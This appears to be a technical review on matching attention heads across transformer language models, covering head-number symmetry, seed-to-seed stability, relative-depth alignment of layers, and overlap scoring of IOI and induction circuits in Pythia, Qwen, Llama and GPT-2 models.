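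Zhu and colleagues prove their results for the hidden units of MLPs, but the reasoning carries over to heads because standard initialisation draws every head's slices from the same distribution, and common optimisers such as Adam apply the same update rule to every head. A learning rate that depended on a unit's number would break the second condition. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, breaks it for any fixed choice of units, but the symmetry holds on average over the random choices. Trott notes exceptions among modified architectures, such as Topoformer, which gives its units a spatial layout.

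Using relative head position in a matching rule therefore makes matching worse. Suppose a researcher compares a 12-head layer with a 16-head layer and accepts two heads as counterparts only if their relative positions differ by at most 0.1. Only 34 of the 192 possible pairs of head numbers pass. If the two models trained independently, every pair is equally likely for two heads with the same role, so the rule rejects 82% of true counterparts.

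Grouped-query attention restricts how heads can be reordered. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) treats standard attention as the special case in which every group contains one query head. In the general case, the layer's output is a sum over groups, and within each group a sum over query heads that share keys and values. Both sums can be taken in any order, so whole groups can swap places, as can query heads within a group. A query head can't move to another group by itself, because it would then read different keys and values. Similarly, according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), rescaling a shared key or value head requires applying the same factor to every query head in its group.

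With 12 query heads in two groups of six, the number of orderings falls from 479,001,600 to $2! \times (6!)^2$, or 1,036,800. Any query head can still end up at any number, so a head's role can't be determined from its number alone, but two heads' numbers do show whether they share keys and values. The runs of consecutive head numbers in Venkatesh's Qwen2.5 results reflect this sharing.

### Nine seeds of four Pythia models

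If head numbers are arbitrary, researchers have to identify heads by what they do and then look for other similarities. Trott did this for previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained from different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights.

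Trott ran the models on the Natural Stories Corpus, ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's score is the average attention it gives to the token just before the current one:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1).$$

He measured this at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

To study when previous-token heads form, Trott took the highest score of any head in the model at each checkpoint, which doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered. Strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The rise came in about the same window, between 512 and 2,000 steps, in models that differ in size by a factor of 29. A single smooth curve fitted to all four sizes and all nine seeds had an $R^2$ of 0.95, but this is less informative than the shared window, because any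 rising curve would fit fairly well if all the models start without such heads and end with them. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of two different sizes 0.95. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores.

The heads' positions varied more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. One layer is 0.2 on the $\ell/(L-1)$ scale in a six-layer model. Retraining the same small model can therefore move a head almost as far as the 0.21 gap between the top IOI head of Pythia-160M and those of the larger Pythia models. A layer is a smaller step in a deeper model, but anyone claiming that a head's depth changes with model size needs to show that the change exceeds the variation between seeds.

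Across the four sizes, Trott found low positional consistency, with some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. A regression over every head of every model gave a coefficient of −0.11 for layer depth (standard error 0.005), so heads in later layers attended less to the previous token on average. This is compatible with a peak in the middle layers, because the peak concerns the strongest head rather than the average one.

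The positional results are also less secure than the timing results. When Trott instead scored heads by the ratio of previous-token attention to self-attention, the timing results were qualitatively the same but the positional ones were not. Both measures use only attention patterns. Trott didn't ablate the heads, so some may attend to the previous token without contributing much to the model's predictions.

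### Trott's five axes of correspondence

Trott uses these results to illustrate a wider argument about what "the same circuit" could mean. He proposes five axes along which a finding might carry over from one model to another: function, position, relation, when a component forms during training, and where it lies in the space of weights or activations.

| Axis | Claim about previous-token heads in two models |
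|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have heads that attend to the preceding token and pass on information about it |
| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | The heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | The heads feed induction heads in both models |
| Configurational | The heads' weights or activations occupy a corresponding region of the space |

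Trott regards function as the minimum standard and probably the only strictly necessary one. The other axes add confidence and help describe how two circuits differ. Positional matching can therefore support the claim that two heads are counterparts, but it can't define what a counterpart is. It also considers only a head's layer, not its number within that layer.

Heads are still easiest to compare by position, which requires only a published list of heads for each model. Comparing them by function or relation requires running and intervening on both models, and comparing their development requires checkpoints from throughout training, which few developers release.

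Previous-token heads agree well on the developmental axis but poorly on the positional one. In his blog post about the paper, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott reports that induction heads agree on every axis except the configurational one, which he believes nobody has tested for them.

### How well heads match across retrained models

Trott followed one simple type of head. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, researchers looked for a counterpart to every head, whatever its role, in models that differ only in their random seed. They trained 26 small architectures with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers, some with MLPs and some without. They trained the 12-layer models, which have the shape of GPT-2 small, five times each and the others 50 times each, for 1,210 models in total.

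They matched heads by attention pattern in four steps.

1. Run two models on the same 100 prompts and record each head's attention weights as a matrix for each prompt.
2. Flatten the matrices into vectors and compute the cosine similarity between a head in the first model and each head in the same layer of the second, averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest of these averages as the head's match in the second model.
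4. Repeat this with every other training run and average the results.

For a head $h$ in run $m$, with $\bar{s}_n(h, h')$ as its average similarity to head $h'$ in run $n$, the stability score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_{h'} \bar{s}_n(h, h').$$

The maximum runs over all heads in the layer, so the score is the same however either model numbers its heads.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose towards the end. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network. In GPT-2 small, that range contains the induction and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, but the study did not test those roles.

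A similarity score of 0.70 is a weaker match than it sounds, because attention weights are never negative and so the score can't fall below 0. Two heads that both attend mainly to the first token will also score high, even if they otherwise differ.

Some middle-layer heads have their counterparts in another layer, but this explains only a small part of the dip in scores. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers, but the scores rose only slightly and the overall trend remained.

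The study also found that layers with larger query weights had less stable heads in most architectures. The correlations range from −0.84 to −0.03 in the eight-layer models, and are −0.51 and −0.82 in the two 12-layer models. The correlations for the two-layer models are all exactly 1 or −1, but these are uninformative because any two points lie on a line.

An experiment supports the link between weight growth and unstable heads. The researchers retrained every architecture with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with a form of weight decay that keeps weights from growing large. Heads in the deeper models became clearly more stable, and the models predicted text about as well as before. But the least stable layers stayed in roughly the same places, so weight growth may explain how unstable the heads are without explaining why the middle layers are the least stable.

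A simpler explanation is that early and late heads are easier to match. The same study found that heads in the first and last layers tend to resemble others in their layer, while middle-layer heads are more distinct. Because the matching procedure can assign several heads to the same partner, a head that resembles many others is easy to match, whereas a distinct head matches well only with its particular counterpart. Matching heads one-to-one would show how much of the dip comes from this, though it wouldn't remove the effect entirely.

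The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. This is plausible because different sets of heads can add up to similar information, and later layers read only the total. However, the researchers measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another and ignores rotations of the space. Their comparison of attention patterns makes no similar allowance. The contrast suggests that models are more alike in what they represent than in which head supplies it, but the two sets of scores aren't on a common scale.

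### Two Pythia models with the same layers and heads

Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers of 16 heads, and the larger model has more parameters because its vectors are wider. Every head address in one model exists in the other, so a comparison between them needs no rescaling. This makes the pair a useful control for methods that match heads by address.

Head numbers should not correspond between these two models, though layers may well. If one head in layer 12 of each model has the same role, the two heads have a 1 in 16 chance of sharing a number. Much more agreement than that would point to a fault in the method, such as breaking ties by head number, which inflated the overlap in Sheng and Fu's comparison. To check for such a fault, a researcher can shuffle the head numbers within each layer of one model and repeat the comparison. If shuffling consistently lowers the score,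 something other than the heads' roles has linked the numbers.

Zhu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on MLP units. They paired the units of two models to maximize the total similarity of their weights, then tested whether paired units tended to have similar numbers. The models were two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on the same data, with different starting weights and a different data order. At four checkpoints, the test on the weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so there was no sign that the numbers corresponded.

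Li and Shen give less direct evidence from Pythia itself. They took independently trained models of the same size and mixed their weights slot by slot. For Pythia-410M, the loss of the mixed models rose as much as 4.99 above the average of the two originals, so the mixed models worked very badly. Head order is only one reason for this. The rise was 5.65 even when they matched the heads by what their query-key and value-output matrices compute, and also matched the MLP units and the orientation of the residual stream. It fell to 0.37 only after they trained further transformations of both models to reduce the loss directly.

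### When head numbers do correspond

Head numbers do carry over when one model starts from another's trained weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the slices in each slot, but nothing in the process favors moving them to a different slot. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with four unrelated models of the same shape, their test on the weights gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.60. For four models descended from Llama-2-7B, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent. One of the four, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. These tests again used MLP units, but the same reasoning applies to heads.

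A head number can therefore refer to the same head in a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Head (25, 9) in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Khemais found in all five IOI circuits, is a modified copy of head (25, 9) in the base model that Venkatesh studied. Renumbering can't explain why one study pointed to late layers and the other to layer 0. Fine-tuning can change what a head does, though, so heads with the same number may not have the same role.

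Training a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs does not make their head numbers correspond if the small model starts from its own random weights. Matching numbers are good evidence that one model descends from another, but models with mismatched numbers may still be related, because anyone can reorder a fine-tuned model's heads without changing its outputs.

Pruning makes a smaller model by removing parts of a larger one, so the parts that remain descend from parts of the larger model. Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B are documented cases. Zhu and colleagues compared their layers with those of Llama 3.1-8B and identified the layer each one came from.

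Even here, proportional rescaling can give the wrong answer. Suppose a developer removes layers 4 to 7 from a 12-layer model. Layer 8 becomes layer 4 of an 8-layer model, and its relative depth, $\ell/(L-1)$, falls from 0.73 to 0.57 although it is the same layer. Similarly, removing heads 1 and 2 from a layer would turn head 3 into head 1. Converting the numbers correctly requires a list of the layers and heads the developer kept.

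The 3B and 1B models are also related to each other, because both derive from the 8B model. If their circuits look alike, they may have kept the same heads from it, so the similarity would be weak evidence that models trained separately at those sizes develop the same circuit.

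## Shallow and deep models: does the same work happen at the same relative depth?

A head's layer, unlike its number within the layer, limits what the head can read, so it can mean something across models. But relative depth is a fair common scale only if a deeper model stretches the same computation evenly over its extra layers. On that assumption, a head in layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers has its counterpart in a model with $M$ layers at

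$$m = \ell\,\frac{M-1}{L-1}.$$

The formula matches layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16.7 of Pythia-1.4B, but Venkatesh found the larger model's top IOI head in layer 12. Either that head is not the counterpart of the one in layer 8 of the smaller model, or corresponding layers are not at the same relative depth in the two models.

The idea that the same work happens at the same relative depth assumes both that models do the same things in the same order and that each stage takes up the same share of the layers in every model. The evidence is fairly good for a shared order but weaker for equal shares, and most of the evidence on induction heads is against equal shares.

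### Linear maps between two Qwen2.5 models

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether deeper models perform new kinds of computation or spread the same kind over more layers. They compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. The two models share a tokenizer, so they split any text into the same tokens.

For every pair of layers, the researchers trained a linear map $f$ to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. They scored each map by its relative error,

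$$\frac{\lVert h^{14B}_{\ell} - f(h^{1.5B}_{m}) \rVert}{\lVert h^{14B}_{\ell} \rVert}.$$

Csordás and colleagues trained over 1,300 maps to predict the activations in a larger model's layers from those in a smaller model's layers, which used about 80 GPU-days. If the larger model did something new in its extra layers, the smaller model's activations should predict those layers poorly. Instead, the errors formed a clear diagonal, with each layer of the larger model predicted best by the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. The researchers conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one.

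They acknowledge that this rests on a single pair of models. They also judged the diagonal from a heat map, without measuring how straight it is. The two ends of the diagonal would probably match anyway, because both models start from the same tokens and finish by predicting the same next token. A line that bends between those ends would still look roughly diagonal. The residual stream also changes little from one layer to the next (in Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is often close to 1), so a map from a layer two or three away might do almost as well as the best one.

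The same paper has some further evidence for even spacing. In Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the layers' contributions shrink sharply relative to the residual stream near the middle of the network. The 8B model has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80, so the drop occurs at a similar relative depth but very different layer numbers. Qwen3-32B is an exception. Its early layers seem to work independently, and it starts combining information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. The 8B and 14B Qwen3 models behave much like Llama.

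### Nearest neighbours across 24 models

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) tested many more models, with 16 to 80 layers. Its method doesn't require a shared tokenizer or any training.

1. Run 2,048 web texts through a model and record the activations at the last token after each layer.
2. For each text and layer, find the ten other texts with the most similar activations.
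3. For a layer in one model and a layer in another, compute the average share of these ten neighbours that the two layers have in common.

Neighbours chosen at random would match about 0.5% of the time. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six, yet layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. So the models seem to pass through a similar sequence of distinct stages.

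Across all the models, layer pairs near the diagonal were more similar on average than other pairs. A simple t-test gave a p-value of at most $8 \times 10^{-7}$ for every pair of models, but it wrongly treats neighbouring layers as independent. So Wolfram and Schein also compared each result with scrambled versions that kept small blocks of neighbouring layers together. The largest p-value in this test was about 0.005, or 0.015 with bigger blocks, which is still good evidence of a shared order.

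It is not evidence of even spacing, because of how the test defines "near the diagonal". For models with $n$ and $m$ layers, where $n \geq m$, layer $j$ of the shallower model counts as near layer $i$ of the deeper one if

$$j \leq i \leq j + n - m.$$

The band's lower limit comes from matching layers by counting from the start, and its upper limit from counting from the end. Matching by relative depth gives a layer between these limits. For models with 80 and 32 layers, the band for each layer of the shallower model contains 49 layers of the deeper one.

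In the ice-climbing example, the matched layers are the same distance from the end of each model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42. Wolfram and Schein count from 1, so layer 10 of the Llama model and layer 20 of the Gemma model each have 22 layers after them, and layers 30 and 40 each have two. Rescaling by depth would have matched layer 10 of the Llama model with layer 13 of the Gemma model. But these pairs are only illustrations for a single text, and Wolfram and Schein report that the most similar layers were never far from proportional positions in any pair of models.

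Wolfram and Schein's description of models with very different depths is harder to reconcile with proportionality. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32, correspond almost one-to-one, but the larger model's middle layers correspond to far fewer layers in the smaller one. They describe this pattern as typical, with the first 15 to 20 layers generally matching one-to-one. If layer 15 of Mistral-7B matches layer 15 of Llama-3.1-70B, the relative depths are 0.45 and 0.18. Matching by relative depth would instead pair Mistral's layer 15 with Llama's layer 37, which is 22 layers too late. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs about the same number of layers to parse its input, whereas the middle layers do more optional work. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

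### From whole layers to heads

Both studies compare the whole residual stream, so neither shows that a particular head has a counterpart at the same depth. Similar activations at similar depths don't require similar heads, since Falcon Mamba, one of Wolfram and Schein's 24 models, has no attention heads and still shows the diagonal pattern with every other model.

Even if the same work always happened at the same relative depth, a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small would have 100 possible counterparts in GPT-2 XL, spread across layers 36 to 39. If the larger model takes smaller steps in each layer, as Csordás and colleagues believe, several of those heads might together do what one head does in the smaller model.

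Late layers are probably the hardest to match by relative depth. In the comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B, the later layers all resemble one another, so the diagonal is weaker there. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on what the layers after it computed. If late layers hardly depend on one another, their order should matter less. The name movers of GPT-2 small are in its late layers, although neither study examined GPT-2.

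The correspondence also depends on the text. On random strings of characters, Wolfram and Schein found similar layers across models but no diagonal. Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version matched at every depth on web text, but their late layers diverged on prompts that gave instructions. An alignment measured on news articles may not hold for the short, repetitive sentences of the IOI task.

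### How even stretching can fail

Some work may take a fixed number of layers whatever the model's depth. Detecting that a word has appeared before requires little more than the tokens themselves, so a model can do it in the first few layers. A final adjustment to the prediction might similarly happen a fixed number of layers before the end. Heads that do such work sit at different relative depths in shallow and deep models, even though their function is the same.

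| Position or distance, on the $\ell/(L-1)$ scale | 6 layers | 12 layers | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Third layer from the end | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| One layer | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Three layers | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A related problem is that a head that reads another head's output must sit at least one layer later. That one layer takes up a fifth of the relative-depth scale in a 6-layer model and almost none of it in a 48-layer one. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced one such dependence in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. A head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text. An earlier head had written information about Zambia to that position, and the later head responds to places that don't belong together. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast"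 to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

The main path of the IOI circuit has four such steps, from previous-token heads through induction and S-inhibition heads to name movers. The name movers must therefore be at least three layers after the previous-token heads, which is 0.60 of the depth of a 6-layer model but only 0.06 of a 48-layer one. A deep model can spread these heads much further apart, while in a shallow model the minimum spacing can force some of them into relatively late positions.

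### Where induction heads and function-vector heads sit

Induction heads are the best-documented case. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that five- and six-layer models with MLPs tend to form them in the second-to-last layer, at relative depths of 0.75 and 0.80, while its 24- and 40-layer models mostly have them in the first half. Induction heads need a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but that explains only part of this shift, because it would still allow an induction head in layer 1 of a 6-layer model, at a relative depth of 0.20.

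Model families differ too. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, Venkatesh found a cluster of strong induction heads in layers 14 to 20, at relative depths of 0.52 to 0.74. In Pythia-160M, Venkatesh found one dominant induction head, in layer 8. The larger Pythia models had many high-scoring heads scattered across layers, so the average layer of these heads is a poor guide to where any one of them is.

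*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 6 to 48 layers. A function-vector head carries a summary of a task, such as naming a country's capital, that the prompt demonstrates through examples. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct answers, and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly. They scored induction heads by attention patterns on repeated random tokens.

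Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads were generally in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper. This supports a shared order across models with a wide range of depths, but the sample is small in small models. They took the top 2% of heads for each role, which is about one head in Pythia-70M and 24 in GPT-2 XL.

In another experiment, they used prompts with shuffled examples and added the combined output of the function-vector heads to the residual stream one third of the way through each model. In most of the models, this recovered most of the accuracy that the model had with correct examples. It failed in Pythia-2.8B, but depth alone can't be the reason, because Pythia-6.9B has the same number of layers (32). Inserting this information at the same relative depth therefore works reasonably well, though other layers might have worked as well.

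Heads with the same role can also appear at many depths in one model. Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout Claude Haiku 3.5. The early ones often copy literally, by finding an earlier occurrence of the same token. Later ones match more loosely, for example by linking a word to its translation or a rhyming word. The usual induction score is based on exact token matches, so it misses some of this looser matching. Observations from one model can't show how depth changes with size, but these do show that where researchers find induction heads depends on which behaviour they count as induction.

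In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), researchers deepened a four-layer model by duplicating its layers and training the copies further, so the ancestry of the heads is known. Twelve of the strongest induction heads in the final model descend from four heads in the original, an average of three each, spread over different depths. Rescaling depth therefore can't identify a single correct match for an original head, because all its descendants are genuine counterparts. Most models aren't built this way, but one head in a small model may still correspond to several in a large one.

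### Predicting induction heads from a landmark

The simplest alternatives to rescaling are to count layers from the start, which gives $m = \ell$, or from the end, which gives $m = \ell + M - L$. Counting from the start suits work done soon after the model reads the tokens, and counting from the end suits work tied to the output. Neither rule is likely to suit a whole circuit that runs from early layers to late ones.

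A landmark alignment uses a head whose role researchers have identified in both models. If the landmark is in layer $a$ of the first model and layer $b$ of the second, they can stretch the layers before and after it separately. For layers from $a$ onwards,

$$m = b + (\ell-a)\,\frac{M-1-b}{L-1-a}.$$

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) locates heads in three Pythia models, which makes it easy to compare their relative depths. Xu measured how much attention a head pays to a target position, relative to what it would pay if its attention were spread evenly. The strongest previous-token head is in layer 3 of Pythia-160M (12 layers), layer 5 of Pythia-410M (24 layers) and layer 3 of Pythia-1B (16 layers). Pythia-1B is the largest of the three models, but Pythia-410M has the most layers.

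The previous-token head can serve as the landmark, and the induction heads as the test of the alignment. Pythia-160M has induction heads in layers 5 and 8. For layer 5, the formula gives a corresponding layer of $5 + 2 \times 18/8 = 9.5$ in Pythia-410M. The table also includes a simpler rule, which places a head the same number of layers after the landmark in both models.

| Rule | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
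|---|---|---|
| Equal relative depth | 10.5 and 16.7 | 6.8 and 10.9 |
| Count from the start | 5 and 8 | 5 and 8 |
| Count from the end | 17 and 20 | 9 and 12 |
| Landmark, then stretch | 9.5 and 16.3 | 6.0 and 10.5 |
| Landmark, then a fixed number of layers | 7 and 10 | 5 and 8 |
| Layers of induction heads that Xu names | 7, 8 and 11 | 4, 7 and 7 |

Matching relative depth predicts induction heads too late in both models, and scaling depth from the previous-token head onward is hardly more accurate. Keeping a fixed number of layers between the previous-token head and the induction heads gives the closest predictions. In these three models, induction seems to need a few layers after the previous-token head rather than a constant share of the network.

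This example does not establish a general rule. The three heads in Pythia-410M are among 11 that pass Xu's threshold, and the others may be in later layers. Xu also selected the heads in Pythia-160M by a different procedure and tested only one training run of each Pythia model.

Head depth can vary widely between training runs. Xu trained a small 8-layer model six times on a task that required retrieving a code word from earlier in the text. In one run, the heads that Xu's method picked out were all in layer 0. In the other five, they were in layers 5 to 7. Xu also tested a GPT-2-style model with the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-160M, so the two models' layer numbers can be compared directly. Its strongest previous-token head is in layer 6, while Pythia-160M's is in layer 3, a difference of 0.27 in relative depth.

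The strongest head of a given type can also be the wrong landmark. In OLMo 1B, a model of similar size from another family, the strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, but two of the three induction heads are in layers 2 and 4. A head in layer 11 can't feed heads in earlier layers, so using it as the landmark would put the roles in the wrong order. Weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 and 1 are better candidates.

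Ablation can help check the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads. In Pythia-1B, ablating eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy on the induction task from 4.05% to zero, while ablating random heads from the same layers gave 4.40%. This suggests that induction depends on the group, though it doesn't identify which previous-token head feeds which induction head. The random control is also unreliable, because ablating different random sets of heads in a related test on the same model gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36%.

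### Aligning layers by similarity

With several landmarks, a researcher can stretch each stretch of layers between them separately. The result is a monotone alignment, which preserves the order of the layers but lets the spacing vary. Layer similarity can produce one without any identified heads. Let $c(i,j)$ be one minus the similarity of layer $i$ in one model and layer $j$ in the other. The cheapest path that pairs the first layers, pairs the last layers and never goes backwards follows from

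$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Here $D(i,j)$ is the lowest total cost of reaching that pair of layers. This method, called dynamic time warping, is also a standard way to align speech recordings at different speeds. For Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, it could pair the early layers one-to-one and then pair each middle layer of the smaller model with several in the larger one, which a single scaling factor can't do.

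Which layers match depends on the similarity measure. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) proposes a measure based on Jaccard overlap. For each layer, the method builds a dictionary of activations, adding a new one whenever the existing entries can't reconstruct it well. Each entry is labeled with the prompt and token it came from. Activations from two models aren't directly comparable, but these labels are, so the overlap between two sets of labels measures how similar the layers are. Leask and colleagues report that their measure outperforms CKA and other established methods at matching corresponding layers. Such tests use networks with the same architecture, where the correct match is known, but it isn't known for a 12-layer and a 48-layer model.

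Monotone alignment also assumes that roles appear in the same order in both models, which need not be true for heads that don't depend on each other. Duplicate-token and previous-token heads can both work from the tokens alone, so their order could differ between models. If it did, no monotone alignment would match both roles correctly.

The extra flexibility can also produce false matches. If a researcher adjusts the alignment until two circuits line up, the circuits will overlap whether or not their heads do the same work. The landmarks or texts used to set the alignment therefore need to be separate from the heads being compared.

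## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and medium: from coordinates to an overlap score

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium are a good test of positional comparison because researchers have published IOI heads for both, using almost the same method. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated Wang and colleagues' path-patching analysis, this time on GPT-2 medium. They used 1,000 sentences, and the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in all of them.

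### The heads in GPT-2 medium, role by role

Merullo and colleagues report that all the components of the small model's circuit are active in the medium model, with minor differences. They do not list all the heads, but their count of heads shared with a second task implies that the IOI circuit has 29. The text names 16 of these, none of which is a previous-token or backup head. The named heads allow a comparison of four roles, with relative depth defined as $\ell/(L-1)$.

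| Head role | Layers in GPT-2 small | Mean relative depth | Heads in GPT-2 medium | Mean relative depth | Earlier in medium by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 0.48 | (6, 15), (7, 2), (9, 9) | 0.32 | 3.6 layers |
| S-inhibition | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 0.68 | (12, 3), (13, 4), (13, 13) | 0.55 | 3.0 layers |
| Name mover | 9, 9, 10 | 0.85 | (14, 14), (15, 14), (16, 2), (16, 15), (17, 4), (18, 5), (19, 15), (20, 6), (20, 12) | 0.75 | 2.3 layers |
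| Negative name mover | 10, 11 | 0.95 | (19, 1) | 0.83 | 3.0 layers |

The first three roles, each of which feeds the next, come in the same order in both models, but every role sits at a smaller relative depth in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, by two to four of medium's 24 layers. The paper's choice of which heads to list as name movers probably doesn't explain this gap, because adding the eight backup heads to the small model's name movers would raise their mean relative depth to 0.89 and widen the gap.

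Results from the two larger GPT-2 models give some support. Merullo and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the logits in GPT-2 large and XL and listed the ten strongest heads for IOI. They are in layers 20 to 32 of 36 in large and 28 to 42 of 48 in XL, with mean relative depths of 0.74 and 0.80. The five heads with strong direct effects in GPT-2 small average 0.89, and the nine movers and one negative mover in medium average 0.76. So the heads that write the answer are relatively earlier in all three larger models than in small, but their relative depth shows no steady trend from medium to XL. Each figure comes from one training run.

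Heads with the same role label can also behave differently in the two models. Head (19, 1) in GPT-2 medium helps the model, unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. It attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, and it contributes more to the logit difference than any other head. The ordinary name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, while a mostly different set of earlier heads, including (16, 0), (18, 2) and (18, 9), shapes the queries of (19, 1).

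Two of the 16 entries are uncertain. The third inhibition head is listed as (13, 13) in the main text and (13, 14) in an appendix. Head (14, 14) is on a list of the strongest IOI movers but is missing from a later count of heads that IOI shares with another task. Slips like these hardly affect a mean depth, but they can change a score that depends on exact addresses.

### Exact matching and the arithmetic of grid sizes

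To turn the two lists into an overlap score, a researcher has to decide when a head in one model counts as the same as a head in the other. The strictest rule is that both relative coordinates must be equal. With $\ell/(L-1)$ and $h/(H-1)$, a head $(\ell, h)$ in GPT-2 small matches a head $(m, g)$ in GPT-2 medium only if

$$\frac{\ell}{11} = \frac{m}{23} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{h}{11} = \frac{g}{15}.$$

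The numbers 11 and 23 have no common factor, and neither do 11 and 15, so each equation holds only at 0 and 1. The 12-by-12 and 24-by-16 grids therefore share only their four corners. None of the 26 IOI heads in GPT-2 small is at a corner, so the overlap is 0 no matter which heads GPT-2 medium uses.

Dividing by $L$ and $H$ instead gives $m = 2\ell$ and $g = 4h/3$. Every layer of the small model then has an exact match in the medium model, as do heads 0, 3, 6 and 9 in each layer, so 48 cells coincide. Twelve of the 26 heads are in those cells. With the half-step formula, $(\ell + 0.5)/L$, no layers coincide, because the middle of a layer in a 12-layer model always falls on a boundary between two layers of a 24-layer one. The number of possible matches is thus 4, 48 or 0 depending on the formula, even though the formulas differ by less than 0.09 at any layer. The 16 named heads in GPT-2 medium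 give an overlap of 0 under all three formulas.

Exact matching therefore measures mainly whether the models' dimensions have common factors, and any useful comparison needs a looser rule.

### Rounding, binning and one-to-one assignment

One option is to round the larger model's heads to the smaller grid:

$$\ell' = \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{11\,m}{23}\right), \qquad h' = \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{11\,g}{15}\right).$$

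This mapping is many-to-one. Each of the small model's 144 cells receives either two or four of the medium model's 384 heads. Two movers, (14, 14) and (15, 14), map to (7, 10), so the circuit's 16 heads become 15 cells before the comparison starts.

The result of rounding also depends on the direction of the mapping. Head (7, 10) in the small model maps to (15, 14) in the medium one. If the small circuit were only (7, 10) and the medium circuit only (14, 14), they would overlap completely on the small grid and not at all on the medium one. When heads are mapped from small to medium, 240 of the medium model's cells can never match, because no head in the small model rounds to them. For the actual circuits, the overlap is 0 in both directions.

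Dividing depth into six bands and head numbers into four puts both models on the same grid of 24 bins, each holding six heads of GPT-2 small or 16 of GPT-2 medium. The small circuit occupies 14 of these bins and the named medium heads occupy 11, with seven in common, for a Jaccard overlap of 7/18, or 0.39. This is close to chance, since placing 14 and 11 occupied bins at random would produce about six in common. Only four of the seven shared bins contain heads with the same role in both models. The score also depends on where the bin edges fall, since layers 16 and 19 of the medium model share a band while the neighbouring layers 19 and 20 do not.

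The fourth rule sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and pairs heads one-to-one. If $z_{ab}$ is 1 when head $a$ is paired with head $b$ and 0 otherwise, the task is to choose the pairs so as to maximise

$$\sum_{a,b} z_{ab} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_b z_{ab} \le 1, \quad \sum_a z_{ab} \le 1, \quad z_{ab} = 0 \text{ if } |x_a - x_b| > \varepsilon.$$

Standard assignment algorithms, such as the Hungarian algorithm, solve this quickly. Here $x$ can be relative depth alone, since head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models. Adjacent layers in GPT-2 small are 0.09 apart, so with a tolerance below about 0.045, some of the medium model's layers could not match any layer in the small model.

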